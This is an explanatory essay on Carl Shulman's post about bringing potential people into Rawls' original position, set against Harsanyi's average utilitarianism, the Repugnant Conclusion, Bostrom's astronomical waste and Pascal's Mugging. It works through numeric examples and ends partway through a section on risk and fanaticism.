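# Carl Shulman on Rawls' original position, potential people and Pascal's Mugging

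## The ideas the post brings together

*Rawls' original position, potential people, and Pascal's Mugging* is a 678-word essay that Carl Shulman published on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium on 16 July 2012. It starts from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Shulman asks what would matter to these people if some of them might never exist. He answers that they would care about features of society other than population, because even accepting the Repugnant Conclusion (the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one) would give them only a negligible chance of existing.

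Shulman writes on existential risk, artificial intelligence and the ethics of very large populations. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016) listed him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, he has blogged since 2006 and written papers with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the institute, since 2012.

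The post's title refers to two literatures that are seldom discussed together. Rawls and his critics argued about justice among the members of one society, while Pascal's Mugging began as a blog puzzle about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Expected value links the two, and is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### The original position

Rawls set out the original position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is an imagined meeting at which people, called the parties, agree once and for all on principles for the basic institutions of their society: the constitution, the economy and its rules of property, and the family. The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides from them their class, race, gender, intelligence, strength, religion and idea of a good life.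 They keep their general knowledge of psychology, economics and biology, and they know that they have certain fundamental interests, whoever they turn out to be. They are given a list of the main conceptions of justice and pick the one that best serves those interests.

Rawls withheld so much information from the parties to avoid a problem in John Locke's older version of the social contract, in which the people who agree on a government know exactly who they are. The rich can hold out for good terms because they know they are rich, and most of the others might rationally give up their political rights to get the benefits of living under a government. Locke could therefore regard a constitutional monarchy as legitimate even if only men of property voted. Rawls removed the information that lets people bargain for their own side, so a party who does not know whether she owns land, for example,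 has no reason to favour landowners.

No such meeting ever took place, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made. Rawls did not claim that they were. He meant the original position as a device "to help us work out what we now think" about justice. If its conditions capture what we already regard as fair, we are committed to its results. Anyone who wants to change those conditions, including Shulman, therefore has to show that fairness calls for the change. This applies to admitting potential people (people who could exist but may never do so, depending on what is chosen), which Rawls himself refused to do.

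### Rawls against Harsanyi

Rawls thought the parties would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities of wealth and position only where these benefit the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device in the 1950s, thought they would choose a form of utilitarianism. Some figures from Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and the original position* (2022) show the difference. Each society has five members, and each number represents how well one member fares.

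| | A | B | C | D | E | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society One | 10 | 45 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 43 |
| Society Two | 60 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 20 | 40 |

A party who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, compares only the lowest scores and takes Society Two. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being any of the five people. In Society One she has a one-in-five chance of 10, a one-in-five chance of 45, and so on, so her expected welfare is 2 + 9 + 8 + 14 + 10 = 43. In Society Two it is 40, so she takes Society One. Her expected welfare always equals the society's average welfare, which is how Harsanyi gets from self-interest under ignorance to average utilitarianism.

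Maximin looks too cautious. It would still favor Society Two if everyone in Society One except A were raised to a million. In a 1975 paper, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so a follower of maximin would stay in New York. A more technical objection, which *Original position arguments* recounts, is Amartya Sen's point that Rawls' principle can violate the strong Pareto principle, on which a change that helps someone and hurts nobody is an improvement. Raising D in Society One from 70 to 80 doesn't change the lowest score, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the change. One fix is to compare the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if they tie, and so on.

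Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for everyday decisions, but argued that the original position is a special case for three reasons. First, the veil leaves the parties with no basis for estimating probabilities, a point emphasized in notes from Pomona College. Second, his principles already guarantee an acceptable minimum, and the parties care little for what they might gain above it. Third, the rival principles could leave some people with lives that nobody could accept, such as slavery, if that raised the average. Harsanyi replied to the first reason that people in complete ignorance should treat every possibility as equally likely.

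Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about more than decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities because he wants to model reciprocity between autonomous people, while Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities because he wants an impersonal standpoint that adds up everyone's welfare. That seems right. A "negligible chance of getting to exist" is a probability, so an argument like Shulman's that relies on it needs parties who reason more like Harsanyi's than like Rawls's.

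### What changes when the population can grow

Harsanyi's result is usually stated for a fixed number of people, in which case it makes no difference whether one maximises average or total welfare. The total is the number of people multiplied by the average, as the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* notes. If two societies each have five people, and average welfare is 43 in one and 40 in the other, the first also has the higher total (215 against 200).

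If Society One gains a sixth person, F, whose welfare is 30 and whose life is well worth living, and the other five are unaffected, total welfare rises from 215 to 245, while the average falls from 43 to just under 41. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, counts this as an improvement. Average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest welfare per person, counts it as a loss, even though F is glad to be alive.

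Harsanyi's chooser prefers the society with higher average welfare here because she assumes that she will be somebody in either society. She compares a one-in-five chance of being each member of the smaller society with a one-in-six chance of being each member of the larger one. F's existence slightly lowers her expected welfare and brings her no benefit, since she was never at risk of not existing.

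Maximizing total welfare also leads to a problem. A handout from the University of Maryland describes a world B with twice as many people as world A, all of them somewhat worse off but still more than half as well off, so B has the greater total. Repeating this step, with more people and lower welfare each time, leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For example, a population with a welfare of 0.1 each, lives barely worth living, has a greater total than ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, as long as it numbers more than ten trillion. Most people find it very hard to believe that the world with the larger population is better. Average utilitarianism avoids this conclusion, but its verdict on F counts against it.

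### Astronomical waste

In practice, the choice between totals and averages most affects how much the long-term future matters. If lives go equally well, it matters little to someone who cares about averages whether humanity lasts another century or another billion years, while for someone who cares about totals, almost everything of value may lie in the future.

Bostrom put numbers on this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, somewhat more than now live on Earth, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean roughly 10^14, or a hundred trillion, fewer lives.

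Bostrom also gave a larger, less cautious figure, which assumes that computers could run human minds. On one estimate, a planet-sized computer drawing on the power of a star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and Bostrom allowed 10^17 for a human brain. That gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster, so each second of delay loses about 10^29 potential lives. In March 2012, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman cited Bostrom's paper for the point that the Sun puts out vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses.

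Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the available resources, whereas extinction wastes all of them. If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that a delay of more than ten million years would be worth accepting for a one percentage point cut in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A total utilitarian should therefore put reducing such risks before nearly everything else.

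The more general claim about astronomical stakes is that the future could hold so many lives that small changes in existential risk outweigh most other effects of what we do. Even on the cautious figure, and counting only the people of a single century, lowering the risk by one part in a billion is worth 10^14 lives in expectation. This kind of arithmetic invites the comparison with Pascal's Mugging.

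### Pascal's Mugging

The name "Pascal's Mugging" alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God's existence, however doubtful it is, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake. Many people attribute the wager's flaws to the infinite reward. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, built a case that doesn't involve infinity.

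In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This number is finite but enormous. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows, 3^^^3, give a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability gives a number that is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

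So the victim cannot dismiss the threat just by thinking the stranger is almost certainly lying. Her confidence would have to match the size of the threat, and Yudkowsky worried that a well-built reasoner's would not. On a standard formal account of learning from evidence, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer. But "3^^^^3" takes only six characters to write, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky turned the threat into an offer to save that many people for the same five dollars, which leads to the same calculation.

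In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a three-page dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal sensibly replies that he doubts the man has 20,000 livres, so the larger promise is much less likely to be kept.

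The mugger then offers happiness instead of money, claiming to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of it. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit, and he is neither risk-averse nor inclined to discount the future. He gives one chance in a quadrillion (10^15) that the powers are real, and one in ten quadrillion that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger can exploit this last estimate because Pascal gives it before hearing the size of the promise.

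The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of ten quadrillion happy days, at one chance in ten quadrillion, is worth exactly one day in expectation, and the deal breaks even. The mugger offers a thousand quadrillion instead:

(1 / 10^16) × 10^18 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal's expected gain is 99 happy days. He admits he can't find a flaw in the mathematics and wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity. The mugger assures Pascal that his own powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

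Pascal is acting on a general view that philosophers call fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, however small, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *p* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever *V* is greater than *v* divided by *p*. In Pascal's case *v* is one day and *p* is one in ten quadrillion, so he will hand over his wallet for any promise of more than ten quadrillion days.

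In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns to confront one of Pascal's descendants, and he argues from research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers.

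## The argument from an original position that includes potential people

Shulman had brought potential people into the original position two months before the July post. In *Utilitarianism, contractualism, and self-sacrifice*, a post of 8 May on Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), he compared many moral duties to fire insurance. A policyholder whose house never burns down loses money, but she was glad to buy the policy because it might have. Similarly, a dying man has a duty not to steal a drug from a chemist who is about to mass-produce it and save millions. He dies if he follows this rule, but almost anyone asked beforehand would want it, since people are far more likely to need the drug than to be in a position to steal it.

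The more people know about their own needs, the less such insurance redistributes. If everyone knew whose houses would burn, only those owners would want a policy, and it would cost them as much as the repairs. Rawls' veil of ignorance removes nearly all such knowledge, so the parties also insure against being poor. Shulman pointed out that one could go further and hide from them whether they will exist. He called this the "super-original position". In it, a world of a trillion people offers a thousand times as many chances to exist as a world of a billion.

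He described this step as an option but did not recommend it. He added that one could go further and hide from the parties some of their basic values, such as a love of pleasure over pain or of beauty over ugliness. "One can get off the train at many points," he wrote, and the practical advice depends on where one does. He said that he remained sympathetic to utilitarianism in many domains, but he did not base that sympathy on the super-original position.

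One of Shulman's examples is registering as a bone marrow donor in the United States. According to basic calculations he cited, a registration has less than a one in 5,000 chance of saving a life, so someone who wants to save as many lives as possible does much better by giving to the best global health charities. But Americans who know they are American gain more from a custom of registering than they lose by it. Because they also know they weren't born in a poor country with malaria, they have a selfish reason to pay for malaria relief only if they go behind Rawls' veil.

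According to the May post, a temporary collapse of civilisation can be almost as bad as extinction from a contractualist point of view, because it kills the people who are currently cooperating. In the super-original position, extinction is far worse than a temporary collapse, because trillions of people might be born after a recovery and a party could turn out to be any of them.

Rawls' principles may give the parties reason to worry about extinction even without this change. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that, on Rawls' own terms, the parties would care greatly about reducing existential risk. They conclude that the parties have reason to reject Rawls' guarantee of democracy, because they doubt that democracy always minimises that risk. The super-original position adds a weight for each future life, so the case against extinction grows in proportion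 to the number of people who might otherwise live.

### From a chance of existing to total welfare

Reconstructing the argument requires four premises, most of which the May post leaves implicit. First, the parties include everyone who could exist under any of the available policies. Second, each party assumes that she is equally likely to be any of these people, which extends Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption from actual people to potential ones. Third, never existing counts as a welfare of zero, which is controversial. Fourth, each party chooses the policy that gives her the highest expected welfare.

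Suppose there are 10^30 potential people. (A single couple could have about 70 trillion genetically different children just from the ways their chromosomes can combine, so this figure is not extravagant.) Policy A is certain to produce ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. Policy B has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10^20 people with the same welfare, and otherwise produces nobody. Policy C is certain to produce 10^14 people with a welfare of 0.1 each, whose lives are barely worth living.

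| | People, if the policy works | Welfare of each | Chance that it works | A party's chance of existing | Her expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10^10 | 100 | 1 | 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Policy B | 10^20 | 100 | 10^-6 | 10^-16 | 10^-14 |
| Policy C | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^-16 | 10^-17 |

Under A, a party's chance of existing is 10^10 divided by 10^30, or 10^-20. Under B, the gamble has a 10^-6 chance of paying off, and if it does, she has a 10^-10 chance of existing, so her overall chance is 10^-16. The lives are equally good, so B is 10,000 times better for her in expectation. C is ten times better than A, so she also accepts the Repugnant Conclusion.

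The size of the pool makes no difference to this ranking. With 10^40 potential people, every number in the last two columns would be ten billion times smaller, and B would still be 10,000 times better than A. For a pool of N potential people, a party's expected welfare is

expected total welfare / N

because people who are never born add nothing to the total. N is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected total is also the best one for each party. A chooser who cares only about herself, and doesn't know whether she will exist, therefore ranks policies exactly as a total utilitarian who maximises expected value would.

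This argument works only if the pool of people behind the veil stays fixed. Harsanyi's chooser divides total welfare by the number of people who will actually live, which changes with the policy. In this setup, total and average utilitarians disagree about who is behind the veil.

### Averages and maximin in the same case

Average utilitarianism's implications for B are less clear, because a world without people has no average. If an empty world scores zero, B's expected average is a millionth of 100, or 0.0001, and A is a million times better. A chooser who is sure that she will exist would consider only worlds with people. The average in those worlds is 100 under both A and B, so she would have no preference between them. C has an average of 0.1, which makes it worse than A on either approach.

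Maximin ranks all three policies equally. Under each, the worst position is never to exist, which counts as zero welfare, and nearly the whole pool is in that position. Comparing the next worst-off people can't break the tie until one has gone through almost 10^30 people who all have zero welfare.

Maximin does worse when some lives are bad. If one of A's ten billion people had a welfare of -1, maximin would rank A below a policy under which nobody ever lives, since the lowest score in an empty world is zero. This ranking reflects the extreme caution that Shulman criticized in the May post, where he complained that Rawls made the parties "infinitely risk-averse for no clear reason". Rawls never proposed maximin for this situation, however, because he excluded potential people from the original position.

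### When every chance is negligible

Shulman's May post compares the chances of existing with one another, which makes a thousandfold difference look important. The July post relies on how small all of these chances are. In a pool of 10^30 potential people, moving from a billion people to a trillion raises a party's chance of existing from 10^-21 to 10^-18. Policy C gives up almost everything that makes life good to fit more people in, and it still raises her chance only to 10^-16, or one in ten quadrillion. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger the same odds of keeping his promise. If she regards this as no real chance, she has little to gain from accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and she can think about what a society is like instead of how many people it has.

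This resembles a common response to Pascal's Mugging, which is to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy "discounting" and lists the mugging among the problems it solves. The victim keeps her money because the chance that the stranger is telling the truth falls below her threshold.

Behind this veil, however, discounting goes much too far. Suppose that the parties ignore any chance below one in a billion. Their chances of existing under A and B are both far below that, so they are indifferent between a flourishing world for certain and a world that will almost certainly be empty. They are also indifferent between A and a policy that enslaves half of the ten billion people, because a party can be enslaved only if she exists, and she ignores her chance of existing.

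Shulman's conclusion that the parties would care about other features of society therefore needs further support. The parties could suppose that they will exist and ask what they would want in that case. But this takes them back to Harsanyi's version, in which potential people play no part.

The May post suggests a more promising answer. It removes the parties' knowledge that they exist before it removes their values, so a party in the super-original position may still know, say, that she prefers beauty to ugliness. She can want the world to go well by that standard whether or not she ever lives in it, which gives her a basis for choosing even if her own prospects are hopeless. This seems to me the best way to make sense of the conclusion, though it doesn't clearly make population irrelevant. A party who values pleasure for its own sake, whoever feels it, may well want more people to feel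 it.

The chances also may not be small in a sense that matters. A woman deciding whether to save money could divide her future self into trillions of possible versions, with slightly different bodies and memories depending on what she eats and whom she meets. Each version is extremely unlikely to exist, but it would be silly to conclude that next year doesn't matter. She adds the chances together, because one version or another will almost certainly be there to spend the money. A selfish party would find it harder to justify adding up the chances of potential people, since they are different people and the party can be only one of them. A total utilitarian doesn't have this difficulty, because she isn't choosing for herself.

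### How close this is to Pascal's Mugging

Total utilitarians have a problem with small probabilities even without a veil, since astronomical stakes might outweigh any short-term concern, as Thomas notes in *The Multiverse and the Veil*. The argument from potential people leads to the same ranking of policies, so it has the same problem.

For a single party, though, B looks rather different from the mugger's offer. The most she can gain is one good life with a welfare of 100, whereas the mugger promised Pascal an astronomical number of happy days. Pascal would also have to give up a wallet he already has, while she gives up nothing certain by choosing B, since even policy A, which is sure to work, gives her only a 10^-20 chance of existing.

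The result also depends on which probability one discounts. The gamble in B has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a party then has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being among those who live. A government that ignored outcomes less likely than one in 100,000 would reject B and keep A, as most people would probably want. The parties are indifferent only if they apply the threshold to their own chances of existing.

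A mugger can still exploit the parties even if the payoff for each of them is modest. Suppose that they must give up A to accept his offer, and that he promises only lives with a welfare of 100. With the pool fixed at 10^30, a party's chance of existing if she accepts is at most the probability that he is honest, so she should refuse if that probability is below 10^-20. But the pool has to include everyone whom he might create. If he promises 3^^^^3 happy people, as Yudkowsky's stranger might, there must be at least 3^^^^3 potential people, and a party's chance of existing under A becomes inconceivably small. Even a probability with enough zeros to fill a Bible is much larger than that, so if the pool is no bigger than his promise requires, she accepts the offer.

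### People who are already alive

People who know that they exist would view B very differently. Suppose that the ten billion people in A are alive today, and that they would also be among the 10^20 if B succeeded. Under A, each of them is certain to have a welfare of 100. Under B, each has a one-in-a-million chance of the same welfare, which is worth 0.0001 in expectation. If B failed, as it almost certainly would, they would die and the other people in B would never live. A is therefore a million times better for them, and adding more people to B would not change this, because none of the extra welfare would be theirs.

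A party who learned that she was one of the living would switch from B to A, even though the policies had not changed. An advocate of B therefore has to explain why living people should set aside the fact that they exist. Rawls could justify setting aside wealth by pointing to the unfair bargaining advantage it gives. The corresponding claim about existence would be that living people take unfair advantage of those who might never be born.

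The living might also be content with futures that a total utilitarian would regard as disastrous. Reflective Disequilibrium gives the example of a future in which pointless competition wastes most of the available resources. This might be acceptable from a contractualist perspective if a small share of the resources went to current humans and let them live happily for a billion years.

Slate Star Codex's *Bottomless Pits Of Suffering* (2014) treats demands like B's as the easiest way to break utilitarianism. Someone points to a "bottomless pit", real or imagined, and everyone in the world has to give up welfare for it forever. Potential people can form such a pit, and so can the unlikely world in which Pascal's mugger is telling the truth. An agreement among the living would avoid both, but Slate Star Codex finds contractualism a little frightening because it "offers too easy an out". I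 think this worry is justified. Shulman noted in May that because animals cannot make deals, the contractualist philosopher David Gauthier could derive rights for helpless animals only indirectly, from the preferences of powerful agents who care about them. The same limit would apply to potential people, who can't make deals either.

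## Whether potential people belong in the original position

Any large policy affects who will be born. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen gives the example of how much each generation saves for the next. Different rates of saving lead people to have children at different times, and often with different partners, so after enough generations the resulting populations might have nobody in common. The parties choose constitutions and property laws, which have the same effect. A meeting of everyone who will actually live therefore can't be assembled until the parties have made their choice. Inviting everyone who could live under any of the options avoids this circularity.

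The philosopher Gregory Kavka complained in 1975 that Rawls' parties, who know that they exist, have "a (possibly justifiable) bias in favor of those already existing". Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes Kavka's remedy. When a party compares two options, she assumes an equal chance of being anyone who exists in at least one of them, and counts non-existence as zero. For example, Society One's five members have a total welfare of 215, and adding F raises the total to 245. The pool has six members, so a party expects 215/6, or about 36, if F is never born and 245/6, or about 41, if F is born. She therefore wants F to be born, while Harsanyi's chooser, who is sure of existing, does not.

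With so small a pool, the party's chance of existing is at least five in six, which is not negligible. The July post's argument depends on a far larger pool. Real policies leave exactly who is born to chance, so Kavka's pool has to include everyone who might be born under either option and soon becomes enormous.

### Doing without an assembly

Rawls refused to treat the original position as an assembly of everyone who will ever live, let alone everyone who could live. He wrote that either idea would "stretch fantasy too far". The parties all belong to one generation, but they don't know which.

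This restriction makes it hard to explain why self-interested parties would save anything for their successors, since nothing they do can change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls first supposed that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants, which critics found ad hoc. Later, following the philosopher Jane English, he required them to choose a principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. But someone who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have done whatever led to her birth, however unjust it was.

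The appeal to fantasy is a weak objection to including potential people, since Rawls' own meeting is imaginary too. Parfit raised a stronger objection in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but we can't suppose that we might turn out never to exist in the actual one. Kavka's simplest answer was to have each party choose on behalf of a client who may or may not exist, much as parents plan for children they haven't yet conceived.

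Thomas makes the argument without a chooser. Suppose Ann will have a welfare of 10 and Bob a welfare of 2. If it doesn't matter morally which of them has which, tossing a coin to decide is just as good. Each then has an even chance of 10 or 2. They would have the same chances if heads gave both of them 10 and tails gave both of them 2, so that arrangement is equally good. Ann and Bob are then in exactly the same position, so the value of the whole arrangement depends only on what an even chance of 10 or 2 is worth to one person. The original society can therefore be judged by that gamble, as it would be behind a veil of ignorance. The argument also works if Bob never exists instead of having a welfare of 2.

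Someone who cares about fairness or equality can reject a step in the argument. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving Ann the 10, and the last arrangement, unlike the second, guarantees equality. Thomas replies to the fairness objection that if the toss were better, it would still be better if it left both people slightly worse off. We would then be preferring a lottery that is certain to have a worse result, apart from who gets what.

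### People whom the principles will never govern

Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, object that principles of justice are supposed to be those that people would choose for themselves. Most potential people will never live under any principles, so it is odd to give them a say. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare this with an argument in Elizabeth Finneron-Burns' 2017 paper on the intergenerational original position. They also reject using trustees, because Rawls wanted the terms of cooperation to be "agreed to by those engaged in it".

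The best reply is that the choice of constitution determines who will be governed. Someone who is merely possible under one constitution is a citizen under another, and excluding her because the parties will pick the first would be circular. Still, this doesn't explain why people who would exist under neither constitution should have a vote. The objection is a serious problem for the super-original position as a contract, but much less of one for Thomas' version, which concerns only which outcome is better, not what people would agree to.

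### What a chance of never existing is worth

A party who may never exist also has to compare existing with not existing, and many philosophers doubt that this comparison makes sense. If Jill is never born, there is no Jill for whom things have gone badly. Thomas asks how a person should evaluate a *chance* of non-existence, and calls this the "risky existential question".

Suppose a woman in early pregnancy can take a vitamin that would give her child, Jill, a very happy life instead of a mediocre one, but would lower the chance of Jill's birth from 95.01% to 95%. Thomas thinks she should obviously take it for Jill's sake. If a very happy life is worth 10, a mediocre one 1 and non-existence 0, the vitamin raises Jill's expected welfare from about 0.95 to 9.5. But someone who thinks that existence and non-existence can't be compared may have to say that these two prospects can't be compared,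 because they involve different chances of existing. If so, a person with this view behind the veil could rank two policies only if they had exactly the same expected population, and hardly any real policies do.

One could instead ignore the chance of non-existence and ask how well Jill's life would go if she existed, a view Thomas calls conditionalism. Suppose there are two options for a frozen embryo. Under the first, it will certainly become Jill, with a welfare of 6. Under the second, it will become Jill with a welfare of 10 if a coin lands heads, and never develop if it lands tails. If non-existence counts as zero, the first option is better for her, with an expected welfare of 6 rather than 5. Thomas and many others think the second is better, as conditionalism implies. But behind the veil, conditionalism leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which Thomas regards as a serious drawback.

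Conditionalism supports Shulman's conclusion more directly than the fact that the chances are small. A party who accepts conditionalism gives no weight to her chance of existing, whether it is one in two or one in 10^30. She therefore ranks policies A, B and C as someone sure of existing would. She rejects the Repugnant Conclusion but doesn't mind a world that will almost certainly be empty.

Some philosophers take a compromise position, denying that a good life is *better for Jill* than never existing but still thinking it worth choosing that she should have one. Thomas shows that they can run the same argument with "worth choosing" in place of "better for". This leads them to total utilitarianism, or to a close relative on which adding a life is an improvement only if that life reaches some minimum level. So doubts about comparing existence with non-existence affect what follows from including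 potential people in the original position, but they aren't enough on their own to exclude potential people.

### An infinite pool

In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), says that the veil can't be made to work if the parties have to consider "the infinite set of possible people who won't come into existence". The obvious difficulty is that probabilities must add up to one. If infinitely many people each had the same nonzero chance of being the party, the chances would add up to infinity, and if each had a chance of zero, they would add up to zero. So the chances can't be equal, and the formula that divides expected total welfare by N has no meaning.

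Thomas avoids this by assuming that only finitely many possible people are relevant to any one choice. That is reasonable when each policy could produce only a finite number of different people. The parties don't need to know the number, because it cancels out of every comparison. But the assumption doesn't work for an infinite universe, as Thomas concedes in the talk *The Multiverse and the Veil*. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 10 and infinitely many have a welfare of -1. In this same world, one can pair each person at -1 with a thousand people at 10, which suggests that a party's expected welfare is nearly 10, or pair each person at 10 with a thousand people at -1, which suggests that it is nearly -1.

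Quiggin would exclude potential people even from a finite pool. He argues that when a family decides whether to have another child, it makes no sense to give weight to the child in the case where the child is never born. He concludes that society should maximise average welfare. In Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), he adds that applied work almost always compares populations by their averages. But statistics such as income per head are meant to measure how well people live, and they don't settle whether more people should exist.

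### Treating the choice as evidence

Leaving potential people out of the original position can have a startling result, which Gustafsson and Mogensen illustrate with what they call Case One. The first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, which gives it a welfare of 5, or save, which gives it a welfare of 1 and creates a second generation with a welfare of 13. The parties know that the second generation will exist only if they choose to save. If no party's existence can depend on their choice, they must all belong to the first generation, so they unanimously choose a welfare of 5 over 1 and leave no descendants.

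Rawls also cannot reply that the veil should have hidden what the parties have learned. The veil is supposed to hide what distinguishes one person from another, and if the parties make this choice, everyone who ever lives will belong to the first generation, so belonging to it will not distinguish anyone.

Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution draws on evidential decision theory, according to which people should choose the option that they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. According to causal decision theory, they should instead choose the option that can be expected to cause the best outcome. The theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box and leave another containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that it contains the million,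 though it doesn't cause the money to be there.

On this approach, the parties regard their choice as evidence of the principles their society follows, not as the cause of its following them. Choosing to save is good news because it suggests that there is a second generation and that they might belong to it. With generations of equal size, each party has an even chance of 1 or 13, for an average of 7, which is more than 5. Because the choice doesn't bring anyone into existence, the assembly can consist of all actual people, past, present and future, without circularity.

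This removes much of the case for admitting potential people. But it also requires the parties to choose the rules of their society while believing that their choice makes no difference to them, which is a strange way to think about an agreement.

The case is harder when the second generation might not exist even if the first one saves. Suppose saving still leaves the first generation with 1 but has only a 50% chance of producing a second generation with 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider three ways to value this prospect.

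| Method | Calculation | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average what each generation can expect if it exists | (1 + 13) / 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Treat every position a party might occupy as equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Find the average in each outcome, then average the outcomes | (7 + 1) / 2 | 4 | 5 |

They decide between these methods with a Pareto principle about plans. If two plans lead to the same people existing, and one makes everyone better off however chance turns out, the parties should not follow the other.

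To see how the first method fails, suppose that the first generation can either accept an even chance of 2 or 10 or take a different gamble, also at even odds. If it wins the gamble, it gets 11. If it loses, it must choose between having 3 with no successors and having 7 with a second generation at 1. The first method would then favour creating the second generation, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4. A party who uses this method and looks ahead values the gamble at 5, the average of the first generation's expected 9 and the second generation's 1. She values the chance of 2 or 10 at 6, so she turns the gamble down. But if she had taken it and planned to have no successors, the first generation would have had 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10, and nobody else would have existed in either case.

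The second method fails a similar test. A party using the third method values the gamble at 7.5 and accepts it. Gustafsson and Mogensen show that this method never violates the principle, and they conclude that the parties would maximise expected average welfare.

Thomas' thesis contains a case that counts heavily against this result. In one lottery, heads creates 99 people with a welfare of 10 and tails creates one person with a welfare of -20. In another, heads creates 99 people with a welfare of -20 and tails creates one person with a welfare of 10. The expected average is -5 in both, so the parties should be indifferent. That is very hard to believe, since the second lottery is worse for 99 people and better for only one. The second method gives the first lottery a value of 9.7 and the second a value of -19.7, which is the sensible ranking.

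### Contractualism without adding up

Some contractualists reject both totals and averages. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and one compares people's objections individually instead of adding them up. If the strength of an objection also depends on how likely the person is to be affected, a potential person with a tiny chance of existing has only a tiny claim.

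In the earlier choice between a good life for ten billion living people and a one-in-a-million gamble on 10^20 lives, each living person stands to lose almost 100 units of welfare if the gamble is taken. If it were refused, each potential person would lose only a 10^-16 chance of a life worth 100 units, or 10^-14 units in expectation. Adding up everyone's claims would favour the gamble, as before, but if claims may not be added up, the living prevail because each of them has far more to lose.

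This is close in spirit to Shulman's July post, in which each party asks what a larger population would do for her. But it works only if the living know they are alive. In the super-original position they don't, so every claim is tiny and none is much stronger than the rest. Refusing to add up claims also has awkward consequences among the living. A one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a billion people would cause about a thousand deaths, yet each person's objection might be weaker than one person's objection to losing a finger.

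### Small chances under total and average views

Thomas considers whether total utilitarians could avoid fanaticism by being cautious about risk. A total utilitarian might say that she adds up welfare only when she knows what will happen. Under uncertainty, she could limit how much a vast population counts.

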